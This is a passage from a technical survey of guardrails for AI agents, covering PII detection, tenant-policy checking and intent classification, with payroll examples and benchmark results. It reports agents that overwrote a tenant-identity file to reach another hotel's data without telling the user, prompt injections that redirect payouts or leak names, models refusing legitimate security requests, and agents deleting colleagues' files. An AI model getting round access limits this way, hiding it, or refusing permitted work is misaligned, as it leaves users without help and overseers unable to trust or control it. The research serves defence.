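| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifiers that are sensitive by themselves | A passport number |
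| 2 | Personal details linked to a name | "Mark Smith's birthday is July 1st" |
| 3 | The same kinds of detail with no link to a person | "Date of Birth: July 1" |

OneShield links items by checking which others appear within a certain number of tokens. It treats a birthday as personal if it belongs to Mark Smith but as harmless if it belongs to Meta, which is a company. OneShield rates a person's name together with a bank account number as highly sensitive, and it masks the data under its template for European law.

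The distance between tokens is only a rough guide to whether they are related, though. If a payroll summary lists the names in one paragraph and the start dates in a table two pages later, a reader can match them easily, but a method that looks only at nearby tokens may treat the dates as unlinked.

### The same number, needed or excessive

A guardrail classifier cannot reach a verdict from PII findings alone, even if the list is perfect and each finding has the right level of sensitivity, because the verdict also depends on why the recipient needs the data. For example, an accountant needs new starters' account numbers to pay them, but not to count how many people joined. The summary and the recipient could be identical in both cases.

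*ReCoPII* (2026), which presents a method for building training data from long Korean documents, calls this problem "same type, different decisions". In its tests, detection by type alone masked nearly all the mentions that people had confirmed should stay unmasked.

The definition of PII varies with the purpose. SPY, a collection of synthetic medical and legal questions, labels only details about the person asking as PII. Privacy Filter also flags other people's details, and only 41% of the tokens it flagged were PII by SPY's definition. Training Privacy Filter further on a tenth of SPY's training data raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96.

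Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, deal with purpose more directly. Their guard intercepts an agent's tool call and judges each value in it. In their example, an agent books a hotel room. Besides the dates, it fills in the user's name, phone number, passport number and home address from a stored profile, because the form has fields for them. ArguShield checks three things about each value:

- **Where it came from.** The user may have typed it in this request, or the agent may have copied it from a profile, a document or an earlier tool's result.
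- **Whether the task needs it.** A value can be necessary, merely useful, irrelevant or in conflict with the request.
- **Whether this recipient may have it.** A clinic may need a medical note that a hotel should not see.

Fixed rules then turn the answers into one of three decisions. ArguShield hides a value that has no reliable source, that the task doesn't support or that this recipient should not receive. It keeps a value only if the value clearly passes all three checks. Otherwise, it removes the value from the call and asks the user. It would do this with a phone number from the profile that the hotel might reasonably want.

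Fu and Fu tested ArguShield on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, with four language models as the agent. Half of the tasks were high-risk, meaning that they had stricter limits on what the recipient could receive. An improper release is a value that went out without approval when the guard should have hidden it or asked. The table gives averages over the four models:

| Protection | Improper releases, standard tasks | Improper releases, high-risk tasks | Standard tasks completed | High-risk tasks completed |
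|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| A privacy instruction in the agent's prompt | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The privacy instruction prevented slightly more improper releases than ArguShield did, but agents given that instruction failed about three in ten tasks, apparently because they withheld values the tasks needed.

ArguShield's 97% task completion rate was measured with a simulated user who approves every request. With a user who refused every request, the agents still completed 93% of the tasks, so the completion rate doesn't depend much on this assumption. It is less clear how well real people would answer. ArguShield asked about roughly one value in five, and users who face that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

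Most of its mistakes were overcautious. In 43% of them it withheld something it should have released, and in 39% it asked an unnecessary question. The other 18% were improper releases, mostly of minor details such as preferences. For financial, medical and similar data, the rate of improper releases was 2% on standard tasks and 1% on high-risk ones.

Removing the check on the recipient increased improper releases the most, followed by removing the check on the source. Removing the check on the task hardly changed releases, but ArguShield generated more questions. A value's type and sensitivity therefore seem less useful to a guard than its source and recipient.

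The method also reduced improper releases on material that Fu and Fu had not designed. The rate fell from 84% to 3% with tool definitions from 26 real services, including Shopify and GitHub, and from 75% to 13% on 123 tasks from AgentDAM, a privacy benchmark for web agents.

The payroll case would be harder for ArguShield for two reasons. ArguShield uses written completion criteria, supplied by the benchmark, to decide what a task needs, but a payroll assistant would have to infer the accountant's purpose from the request. ArguShield also judges one field at a time, and the body of an email is a single field. It could keep or remove the whole summary, but it would need a PII detector's spans to remove only the account numbers.

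### Describing sensitive data in words

Companies also have secrets that no list of PII types covers, such as plans for an unreleased product. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system that lets an organisation define in ordinary language what counts as sensitive. The system checks programmers' messages before they reach an AI coding assistant. A language model reads each message along with a 106-line policy, then returns "allow", "block" or "review". The policy defines eight categories, including passwords, personal data and confidential customer information, and gives 12 worked examples.

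On 927 test messages, the system blocked or sent for review 96.5% of the sensitive ones and falsely blocked 3.0% of the rest. The same model caught only 60.1% of the sensitive messages when a one-line instruction replaced the written policy. Detection therefore depends heavily on the policy, which Park and colleagues spent about 15 minutes refining.

With the same policy text, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.4% of the sensitive messages and Llama 3.1 8B caught 64.1%. The test messages were synthetic because real logs from companies' coding assistants are not available for research, so results on real prompts may differ.

 

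The 17 false blocks show how hard it is to distinguish discussing a secret from revealing one. Seven were questions about procedures, such as how to replace an access key. Another five contained realistic test data. The policy blocks test passwords in a real format but allows obviously made-up values, and the two are hard to tell apart.

### What detectors miss

**Rare names.** Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the Brazilian name Albanir, which resembles Albania. They put the names into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. GPT-5 found 97% of common American names but 72% of the unusual ones, and only 12% of those that resembled mineral names. Flair, an older and much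 smaller name tagger, found 83% of the unusual names.

The passages were deliberately ambiguous, and untrained volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of the harder names. A list headed "new starters" gives a detector more context. Detectors still miss some names more often than others, so a redacted summary could hide Williams and leave Albanir visible.

A detector that is itself a language model can also treat the text it checks as instructions. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising user conversations without personal details. When a message included an innocent request for a different model to keep an unusual name intact, the share of summaries that leaked the name rose from 4% to 18%.

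**Other languages and missing clues.** In OpenAI's tests with a clue before each item, such as "my home number is", Privacy Filter detected 96% of the PII in English and between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages. In English, it detected 92% of phone numbers with a clue before them, 57% with a clue after them and 32% with no clue. For account numbers, the figures were 100%, 92% and 80%. A spreadsheet that names its columns only in the top row may be closer to the no-clue case.

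**Identifying combinations.** A message can identify somebody without containing a name or number. Suppose an employer has 2,000 staff, of whom one in ten works in Leeds, one in twenty is an engineer and one in ten joined this year. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is

2,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1.

A phrase such as "the engineer who joined Leeds this year" may identify a person as well as a name does, but a detector that looks only for listed types of PII will not mark it. PolicyGuard for coding agents can consider a whole message, but two of its 13 misses were partial details that became sensitive when combined.

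PII detectors can miss private information that is paraphrased. For example, "She earns twice the graduate starting salary" reveals a salary without stating it, and Wu and Gong's pattern matcher would have difficulty detecting a figure reworded like this. When people spelled digits out as words, Privacy Filter found 67% of the PII. When a user gave an account number a code name, such as "marigold", and supplied the number later, Privacy Filter missed the number more often the further apart the two were.

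Five more of the misses by PolicyGuard for coding agents were messages that referred to a password or key without quoting it, such as "use the prod key from vault". These messages contain no secret to detect. The danger is in the agent's later actions, so a guard would have to check those.

### The payroll summary

Suppose one line of the summary for the accountant reads "Dana Reed starts on 2 March. Salary account: 40718256." With invented confidences, the detector returns:

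| Span | Text | Type | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Dana Reed | Name | 0.99 |
| 20–27 | 2 March | Date | 0.62 |
| 45–53 | 40718256 | Bank account number | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.8 and an allow-list that contains names, only the account number triggers the rule. The other four new starters' lines produce similar findings, so the detector reports to the guard that the email contains five bank account numbers and where each one is. The guard receives the same list at employers A and B, although their rules differ.

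## Tenant-policy checkers

The PII detector finds the same five account numbers at employers A and B. The tenant-policy checker has to work out what each employer allows, which takes four steps:

1. **Establish the tenant.** The user works for employer A.
2. **Find the applicable rules.** A has a rule about sending bank account numbers outside the company.
3. **Obtain the facts the rules mention.** The rule depends on whether the recipient is an approved accountant, so the checker reads A's list.
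4. **Test the case.** The checker compares the proposed email with the rule and the facts.

A mistake at one step carries into the later ones. If the checker picks the wrong employer, it can apply that employer's rule correctly and still give the wrong answer.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) defines what the last step tests for. Let c be a proposed tool call, T the permitted tools, R the permitted resources and res(c) the resources that the call accesses. The call breaks the policy if

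tool(c) ∉ T, or an applicable condition is false, or res(c) ⊄ R.

Every violation in the *AgentPolicyForge* benchmark uses a permitted tool, so a guard can't detect them by checking only the tool's name. The payroll case is similar, since both employers let the assistant send email and differ only in their conditions for sending it.

### Whose rules apply

A checker could take the tenant's identity from the conversation, from a value that a language model fills in, or from the user's login. Only the login is safe, because anyone who can add text to the model's input, for example through an email attachment, can write "this request is for employer A" and may influence the other two sources.

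Many services let the caller name a tenant and then check that the caller has access to it. This works for ordinary software because the program's code determines which tenant it names. A language model chooses based on everything it has read, including any text from an attacker. The check still protects a user who has access to one tenant, but not someone with access to several, such as a clerk at a payroll bureau that serves both A and B. If E(p) is the set of tenants that person p may access, an attacker who controls the model can reach

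Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p).

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this with hotels as the tenants. In 373 trials, AI agents did a hotel task for a user who had access to three hotels but was working in one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. The researchers counted any data from another hotel as a leak and compared three designs:

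| Design | Trials with a plausible reason | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names a hotel, and the server checks the user's access | 41 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction to stay within one hotel | 33 | 0 |
| The tool has no way to name a hotel | 56 | 12 |

With the first design, agents requested the other hotel's data in 26 trials and received it every time. The server's check worked as intended, because the user had access to that data. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which all declined to request it.

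The evidence that the instruction prevents leaks comes from one model, Claude Opus 5, which leaked in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The remaining 15 trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had not leaked without the instruction either. Baig and colleagues did not test the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, which were much easier to mislead in other trials.

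All 12 leaks with the third design happened outside the tool. The test system kept the current hotel's identity in an ordinary file, and some agents could run shell commands. When the tool gave them no way to name another hotel, seven agents overwrote the file and five wrote a new one. Gemini did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13. None of the agents mentioned it to the user. The researchers' first detector looked for a change in the file's location, so it found only the five new files.

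Removing the tenant from the tool's inputs is not enough if the agent can edit the tenant's identity elsewhere. The real hotel system stores this identity in a digitally signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. Baig and colleagues sent seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credentials to the live server, which rejected them all. But the agent trials didn't use signed tokens, so they don't directly test the full design.

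A guard's own lookup needs the same protection. If a language model runs the guard, its tool should be "get the rules for this action", and the surrounding software should supply the employer from the session. The bureau clerk's login, even when valid, doesn't show which employer the work is for, so the clerk would have to choose one on a screen that the model can't operate, and the session would have to record the choice.

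### The right rules and the right records

A checker that knows the user's tenant can still read another tenant's documents by mistake. *Securing the Agent* (2026) points out that search systems rank documents by relevance, regardless of permission. Suppose the policies of tenants A and B are in one search index, and the guard searches for rules about sending account numbers to accountants. B's rule may be the closest match even when the user works for A. The software therefore has to restrict the search to A's documents before ranking them.

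The facts a checker needs are usually harder to collect than the rules. Wu and Gong note that these facts may be spread across document metadata, identity systems, permission records and the history of earlier actions. Their guard, Sentinel, had them all in one graph, but in practice a checker may have to query several systems.

Queries that follow links between tables can also mix tenants' records, so each linked table needs its own filter. In the hotel system, a query could correctly select one hotel's reservations and then fetch the guests' details from a shared register, including details that another hotel had entered. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once, and that in the worst case 15.7% of rows did. A payroll checker could make the same mistake when looking up A's approved accountants in a directory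 that all employers share.

Database connections carry a similar risk. Software often reuses them to save time, but a reused connection may still have the previous tenant's settings, so the hotel system opens a new one for every request. Opening one over the researchers' network took 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query, though a server closer to the database would connect faster.

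### Giving a model the written policy

Once the checker has the right policy, the simplest way to apply it is to give its text to a language model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) produces that text from documents a company already has, such as product requirements, technical designs and code. One model extracts the rules and sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs, and another model checks the result. Software then turns the rules into a prompt with examples, and security engineers review the prompt before a guard uses it.

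In one human-resources example, the guard allows "Update my address on Workday", which names a task in the company's HR software. It blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because the message contains personal data that isn't anonymised. A scope classifier would probably allow both messages, since both concern HR work.

The automatic steps were not very accurate. The best model found 53% of the rules that security engineers had written for the HR application and 19% of those for a security application. When GPT-4o applied the finished prompts, it classified 68% to 73% of messages correctly, depending on the application and on whether it was judging inputs or outputs. Newer models would probably do better, but the engineers' review is still essential because the guard gives no sign when a rule is missing.

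*AdaGuard* trains models to apply policies they have not seen before. Some training examples change the policy but keep the agent's actions the same, and others do the reverse. The first kind closely resembles the payroll case, where the same email is right at A and wrong at B. AdaGuard lists the rules an agent broke and can handle policies of up to 100 rules.

The largest AdaGuard model has 8 billion parameters. On a test built in the same way as its training data, with 500 violations and 500 permitted cases, it missed 89 violations and falsely flagged 16 permitted cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed only 31 violations but falsely flagged 208 permitted cases. On DynaBench, an outside collection of conversations and rules, GPT-5.2 did better overall:

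| Test | Model | Accuracy | Exact set of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard's own | AdaGuard, 8 billion | 89.5% | 77.1% |
| AdaGuard's own | GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% |
| DynaBench | AdaGuard, 8 billion | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| DynaBench | GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 82.9% |

AdaGuard's advantage on its own test may therefore come partly from familiarity with that kind of example. It handled long policies fairly well, with 88.4% accuracy on those with 51 to 100 rules.

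Errors are easier to find when the guard names the rule it applied. If the payroll guard blocks an email under a rule about medical records, a reviewer can immediately see that it misclassified the email. But the guard would still need a lookup to check whether the accountant is approved.

### Routing through a policy tree

A service with hundreds of policies can't comfortably fit them all in one prompt. Hu and colleagues arrange policies in a tree, and their guard, Jev-Guard, reads only the relevant part. The tree has 85 nodes, 73 of them leaves. Each leaf holds the rules and labels for one kind of review, and 61 of the leaves cover a particular law or a particular provider's terms.

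Jev-Guard is a model with 2 billion parameters. It starts at the root of a tree and chooses one branch at a time until it reaches a leaf, then judges the action by that leaf's rules. To save time, it outputs labels without explanations. A full review averages about 240 milliseconds, including 88 for routing, 71 for the review at the leaf and 75 for a separate decision about whether the action may run.

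The software that calls Jev-Guard must specify the kind of review and, for legal and contractual rules, which law or policy applies. A system using the tree therefore still has to identify the tenant. With this information, the model reached the right leaf in 93.1% of 1,000 cases. Choosing among all 73 leaves in one step was 92.4% accurate, and the difference could be due to chance.

Finding the right rules did not mean that the model applied them correctly. Hu and colleagues gave it the rules in four ways and counted its correct verdicts on 41 compliance cases:

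| What the model received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The leaf it reached through the tree | 18 |
| The leaf it chose in one step | 18 |
| The correct leaf, supplied by the researchers | 18 |
| All 73 leaves in one prompt | 33 |

The tree led to the correct leaf in all 41 cases, and supplying the correct leaf didn't help. The 23 wrong verdicts must therefore come from how the model judges a case once it has the rules, not from routing errors.

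Hu and colleagues did not identify the cause. The model judged 96% of 504 compliance cases correctly in a test without routing, so the form in which it receives a policy may matter a great deal. Reading all the leaves together gave better verdicts but was slower. Over a wider set of 128 cases, it averaged 725 milliseconds, compared with 205 for the tree, and made the model return labels from unrelated policies in 115 cases.

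An operator can edit the tree without retraining the model, but the model's answers may not reflect the edit. Hu and colleagues edited several rules and tested 30 actions whose correct verdict changed as a result. Jev-Guard labels each action as "compliant" or "violation", and separately as "safe" or "unsafe". The compliance label was right both before and after the edit for only 21 of the 30 actions. For example, when the limit on keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the label stayed "compliant" for all six actions that now broke the rule. The safety label was right for all 30 actions, but wrong for six of another 30 whose correct verdict had not changed.

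A more basic problem for tenant rules is that Jev-Guard doesn't use the rules at the leaf when it decides whether an action may run. Hu and colleagues kept the decision separate from those rules because handling harmful material can be legitimate, as when someone saves a phishing email for an investigation. But if employer B added a rule to its leaf that banned emailing account numbers, Jev-Guard could report a violation and still allow the email. To block the email, an operator would have to connect the leaf's result to the final decision and test the connection.

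### Violations that build up

A model can also miss a violation that no single action reveals. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that is allowed to buy one cake and spend up to $200. Each purchase looks acceptable, but together they exceed both limits.

Wen and colleagues trained POLICYGUARD-4B (a different system from the PolicyGuard described earlier) on records of web agents' actions, each paired with one rule. The model has 4 billion parameters and outputs only whether the agent broke the rule. Its accuracy was 90.1%, up from 69.0% for the base model, and it took 22.5 milliseconds per case. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.5% but took 305 milliseconds. Models from the Llama Guard family, which are trained to recognise harmful content, scored between 42% and 58% and tended to give nearly every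 case the same label. Their training evidently does not prepare them to apply an arbitrary rule.

A language model produced most of the benchmark's labels. People who relabelled a sample of 287 cases agreed with 89.8% of the original labels, so the benchmark may be unable to measure much improvement beyond POLICYGUARD-4B's score.

With violations making up about 42% of the cases, the published accuracy and F1 score imply that POLICYGUARD-4B caught about 82% of violations and falsely flagged about 4% of permitted cases. More than three quarters of its errors were therefore missed violations. Wen and colleagues found that many involved running totals or rules that apply only under certain conditions. A payroll rule such as "no more than ten employees' details to one recipient per day" would be difficult for the same reason, although an ordinary program can keep count.

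### Rules that run as code

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes ScopeGate, a program that checks an agent's tool calls without using a language model. It applies these checks in order:

1. **Scope.** The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted value, such as a recipient or a bank account, must be one that the operator has approved.
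3. **Money.** An amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Repetition.** Where the operator requires it, a call that changes something must carry a trusted key, which helps prevent the same payment from going out twice.
5. **Default denial.** The program blocks any call that has not passed every check, including one that causes an error.

Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent propose changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. ScopeGate blocks the call at the authorisation check because the account is not approved, even though the tool is on the list of permitted tools and the account number has the right format. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, ran the same call under its default settings. Mellafe Zuvic found that two other agent toolkits also did not check such values by default.

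The operator's lists have to be stored where the model can't change them. If an agent could add a recipient to the approved list, a planted instruction could make it do that and then send the email.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could learn from earlier refusals. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but ten calls are too few to show much about how often it blocks legitimate ones. A program that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

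The test also exposed a bug in an earlier version, which blocked an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. Computer arithmetic has a special value called "not a number", which is never greater than anything, so that version let it through every time.

ScopeGate would handle the accountant's address well, because an address either is or isn't on a list. The account numbers are harder because they appear in the email's text, not as a separate value, so the PII detector would have to find them first and pass its result to the program.

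*LEANGUARD* supports more complicated rules. People write its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A permit makes a class of actions eligible, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules an action out. The program allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check has failed to run).

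For employer A, a permit could cover emailing payroll summaries. The requirements could be that the accountant is on the approved list and that the user has confirmed the email. A prohibition could cover suspended accountants.

The condition about failed checks prevents a common error. If the record of suspensions is missing, a carelessly written program might treat that as proof that the accountant is not suspended and send the email. LEANGUARD handles missing data as an error and blocks the call.

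The checker takes its facts from the organisation's records and a log of earlier events, so a rule can require that an event happened earlier or that a condition has remained true since. It also ties a user's confirmation to one exact action. If the user confirms an email and the agent then changes the recipient, the confirmation no longer counts.

### Cases the code did not cover

LEANGUARD has 45 rules, written in 583 lines of code, for simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the guard, agents made at least 33 tool calls that broke these rules and changed something. With it they made none, which is expected because the guard blocks every such call. When agents also received the reason for each blocked call, they completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

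A language model then reviewed the agents' actions against the original written policy. It reported violations in 88 of the 1,349 episodes it judged with this version of LEANGUARD, and the guard had allowed every call in them. The disputed calls fall into these groups:

| What the dispute was about | Calls |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer had agreed, where LEANGUARD had recorded a confirmation | 38 |
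| Facts in the records that the reviewing model could not see | 22 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| Transfers to a human agent | 11 |
| Agreement to an action for which the code required no confirmation | 7 |
| Other calls, including three that only read data | 5 |

The reviewing model was wrong in some of these cases. For example, it flagged agents for switching on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad, because it had no data on where the phones were. In others, LEANGUARD could not enforce the policy on when to transfer a customer to a person, because the team had not coded it. Some recorded confirmations were also faulty, because another language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes.

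Two of the rules in the code were also stricter than the written policy, and they were the only reason for 164 of the 1,702 blocks across both versions of the guard. The team had proved that the program follows the rules in the code, but such a proof cannot show that those rules match the policy's intended meaning.

### Written rules or code

Suppose employer A's policy says that account numbers may go only to "our approved accountant", and the accountant is approved for only one of A's two subsidiaries. A language model checking the policy has to interpret the phrase each time and may not always interpret it the same way. If the checker is written as code instead, a programmer has to settle the meaning before it can run, which makes the verdicts consistent. But the programmer may choose the wrong meaning without asking anybody at A.

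Some rules are hard to code. A policy might allow only the data "necessary" for the accountant's work, and no list can specify what is necessary in every case. Even categories that seem simple can be unclear. The HR guard in *Policy-as-Prompt* allows "Send to sample@gmail.com" because it treats the address as anonymised, but a real person could have a similar address.

Written rules are easier to change than code because anybody at the company can edit a sentence, while a code change usually needs a programmer. Adding an accountant to the approved list, however, only changes the data. After editing a written rule, the operator should test both the cases that the edit affects and cases that it should leave unchanged, as Hu and colleagues did.

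A service with hundreds of employers would struggle to write a separate program for each. It could instead use one template and give each employer its own lists and limits, much as OneShield's policy manager has templates for different privacy laws. In a second test, LEANGUARD used a single template of eight rules for applications in seven fields, though people still had to review descriptions of 199 tools.

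Language models can help write code, at some risk. The LEANGUARD team had a model draft its customer-service rules and then corrected them by hand. Mellafe Zuvic is stricter and would not accept any part of a policy that came from a model, even before deployment. Careful human review seems a reasonable compromise for a long policy, provided reviewers also look for rules the model left out.

Coded rules are much easier to audit than a trained model's verdicts. LEANGUARD reran its recorded customer-service episodes through the program and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. AdaGuard names the rules it judges an agent to have broken and explains its verdict, but its training rewarded correct verdicts without checking whether the explanations were true.

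An operator can keep each rule as both text and code. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), each rule has an identifier, a severity, a plain-language sentence and a check that a program can run. To audit an agent, the software replays its actions and tests each one against the records as they stood at the time. If A removes an accountant from its list in April, a later audit still tests a March email against the March list. A payroll service could code its rules on recipients, amounts and running totals in this way, and use a model only for conditions that need judgment.

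### Two employers, two results

The checker should return more than "allowed" or "forbidden", because the guard may have other evidence to consider. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a policy service that reports "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" for every rule. It can also return changes that the caller must make before the action runs, such as removing an access key. With invented rules, the payroll checker could return these results for the same email:

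| Employer | Rule | Result | Evidence | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Account numbers may go only to an approved accountant | Pass | The recipient is on A's list for all five new starters | None |
| A | Salary changes need a manager's approval | Not applicable | The email changes no salary | None |
| B | Payroll summaries may go to the company's accountant | Pass | The recipient is B's accountant | None |
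| B | Account numbers may not leave the company by email | Fail | The PII detector found five account numbers | Remove all five |

If A had approved the accountant only for its northern subsidiary, A's first rule would fail for the two new starters in the south. The checker would then have the guard remove their two account numbers and leave the other three.

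## Intent classifiers

At employer A, the policy checker passes the payroll email because the accountant is on A's approved list. It doesn't check whether the user wanted to send account numbers in the first place. An intent classifier can check this, but people use that name for tools that answer three different questions:

| Question | What the classifier compares | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
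| What kind of request is this? | The message with a fixed list of types | "Payroll report" |
| Does the user mean harm? | The message with its likely purpose | No sign of theft or fraud |
| Does this action serve the request? | A proposed action with what the user asked for | Emailing the accountant does, but deleting a record doesn't |

Sorting requests by type is close to scope classification. The list of types is the same for every user, and once somebody has marked which types belong to the assistant's job, a request's type determines whether it is in scope. Checking a proposed action is different because the standard changes with every request. Deleting a file, for example, can be right for one request and wrong for another. A type classifier therefore computes f(u), where u is the user's request, while an action check computes g(u, a), where a is the proposed action.

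### Sorting requests by type

*JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes an early example, a guard for banking chatbots built from small text classifiers. The guard gives each message a probability for each of six labels: banking-related, off topic, harmful, system attack, vulnerable and complaint. The in-scope score is the probability of "banking-related", and the out-of-scope score is the highest of the other five probabilities.

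Using the highest of the five scores can give odd results. Suppose a message about a failed payment scores 0.40 for banking, 0.35 for complaint and 0.25 for off topic. Banking has the highest score, so the message counts as in scope, even though the two out-of-scope labels, complaint and off topic, add up to 0.60.

JurEE treats "complaint" and "vulnerable" as unsafe, although a customer who disputes a payment or reports financial abuse has done nothing wrong. A bank can use the type of a request to decide who should handle it, but the type is weak evidence of whether the customer is malicious.

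On 2,175 test messages, JurEE had an F1 score of 0.92. GPT-3.5 reached 0.67 when its prompt included two examples of each label. The comparison favours JurEE because it had trained on more than 40,000 messages from the same sources as the test. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. The results gave little support for using an ensemble. Six separate small models scored 0.89 and took 89 seconds to label the test set, while one larger model scored 0.91 in about four seconds.

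Like Persona Guardrail, a classifier of this kind can keep an assistant to its assigned tasks, but it would label the payroll request "payroll report" no matter what the summary contained.

### Guessing whether the user means harm

A harmful purpose is harder to recognise than a topic, because users can hide it and innocent requests can look harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts that existing classifiers were unsure about. For each prompt, people wrote a sentence describing what the user was trying to achieve, then labelled the prompt safe or harmful.

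The annotators often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. They found κ = 0.55. If each person calls half of the prompts harmful, pₑ is 0.5 and pₒ is about 0.78, so two people disagree on more than one prompt in five. These prompts were deliberately hard, but a guard needs help most on hard prompts.

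Ferrao and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to state the user's intent before giving a label. Before training, the model's average F1 score on five outside benchmarks was 0.749. When they rewarded it only for correct labels, it scored 0.818. When they also rewarded it for describing the intent as people had, it scored 0.836. The intent reward therefore helped, but much less than the rest of the training.

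A simpler version of the model often labelled harmful prompts safe when they used a cover story, such as a fictional setting. In real conversations with chatbots, it also flagged many harmless requests that contained alarming words, including a few whose harmless purpose it had described correctly.

### What happens to honest users

Mistaken refusals can especially affect people whose work involves dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students in a competition to defend computer networks against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

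| Requests | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% refused | 11.2% refused |
| A statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% refused | 11.6% refused |

The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and none about analysing logs. They refused half of the requests that contained both alarming words and a statement of authorisation.

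The students' requests differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't prove that the words caused the refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the statements of authorisation and tried again. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They appear to have rewritten only the refused requests, and a model may accept on a second try what it refused on the first, so part of the fall could be chance.

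Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as suspicious because attackers often make them. This is reasonable when a model can't check the statement, but an honest user who explains the situation may be worse off than one who says nothing.

These refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate guards, and newer models may behave differently. But a guard that infers malice from wording could make the same mistake. An organisation can avoid the problem for its own staff by looking up their roles from their logins, so they don't have to argue for permission in the chat.

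### Comparing an action with the request

An action check determines only whether a particular step is part of what the user requested, so it doesn't have to guess at the user's character. *ScopeJudge* tests this on agents that do penetration testing, attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The permission usually covers only some machines and methods.

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues used tasks in which the quickest way to reach the goal violated a limit the user had stated. In one, the agent may read the helpdesk tickets that an analyst's account can see, but may not change who owns a ticket. The agent finds an internal function that would assign a hidden ticket to the analyst, and proposes using it. The function appears in the system's documentation, so the call looks ordinary until someone compares it with the user's request.

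Five professional testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs and judged 7.7% of them to be violations. Eight language models then classified the same calls. Their median recall was 0.005 when they were given only a general policy and the proposed call. Recall rose to between 0.60 and 0.94 when they were also given the user's request.

The figure of 0.005 understates how useful general policies are. Under the policy in the test, the judges had to compare each call with the user's instruction, but they never saw that instruction. A policy with specific bans would have caught some violations. But no general policy could include this user's ban on changing the owner of a ticket, so the judges did need to see the request.

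Precision was much lower than recall. With the request alone, only 28% to 42% of the calls that the judges rejected were real violations. This is less alarming than it sounds, because violations were rare. The published figures imply these rates for three of the judges:

| Judge | Violations caught, request only | Permitted calls rejected | Violations caught, with the agent's earlier calls | Permitted calls rejected |
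|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 13% | 86% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 9% | 43% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 10% | 87% | 7% |

Showing the judges the agent's earlier actions improved GLM-5.2's results on both measures but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more permissive. An operator therefore can't assume that more context improves a guard.

The experts did not fully agree with one another either. The average expert had an F1 score of 0.78 when scored against the majority of the others, and the best judge reached 0.66. The checks were fairly cheap, at $4.20 per thousand calls for Claude Opus 4.8 with the request alone and $3.22 for GLM-5.2 with the earlier calls. Nobody tried to deceive the judges, so the test doesn't measure how well they would perform against an attacker.

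### When the request leaves out the boundary

The users in *ScopeJudge* stated their limits, but most people don't. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the team that built EVOLVE) studied what happens when users leave their limits unstated. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, three agents whose built-in permission checkers can approve actions without asking the user.

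In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

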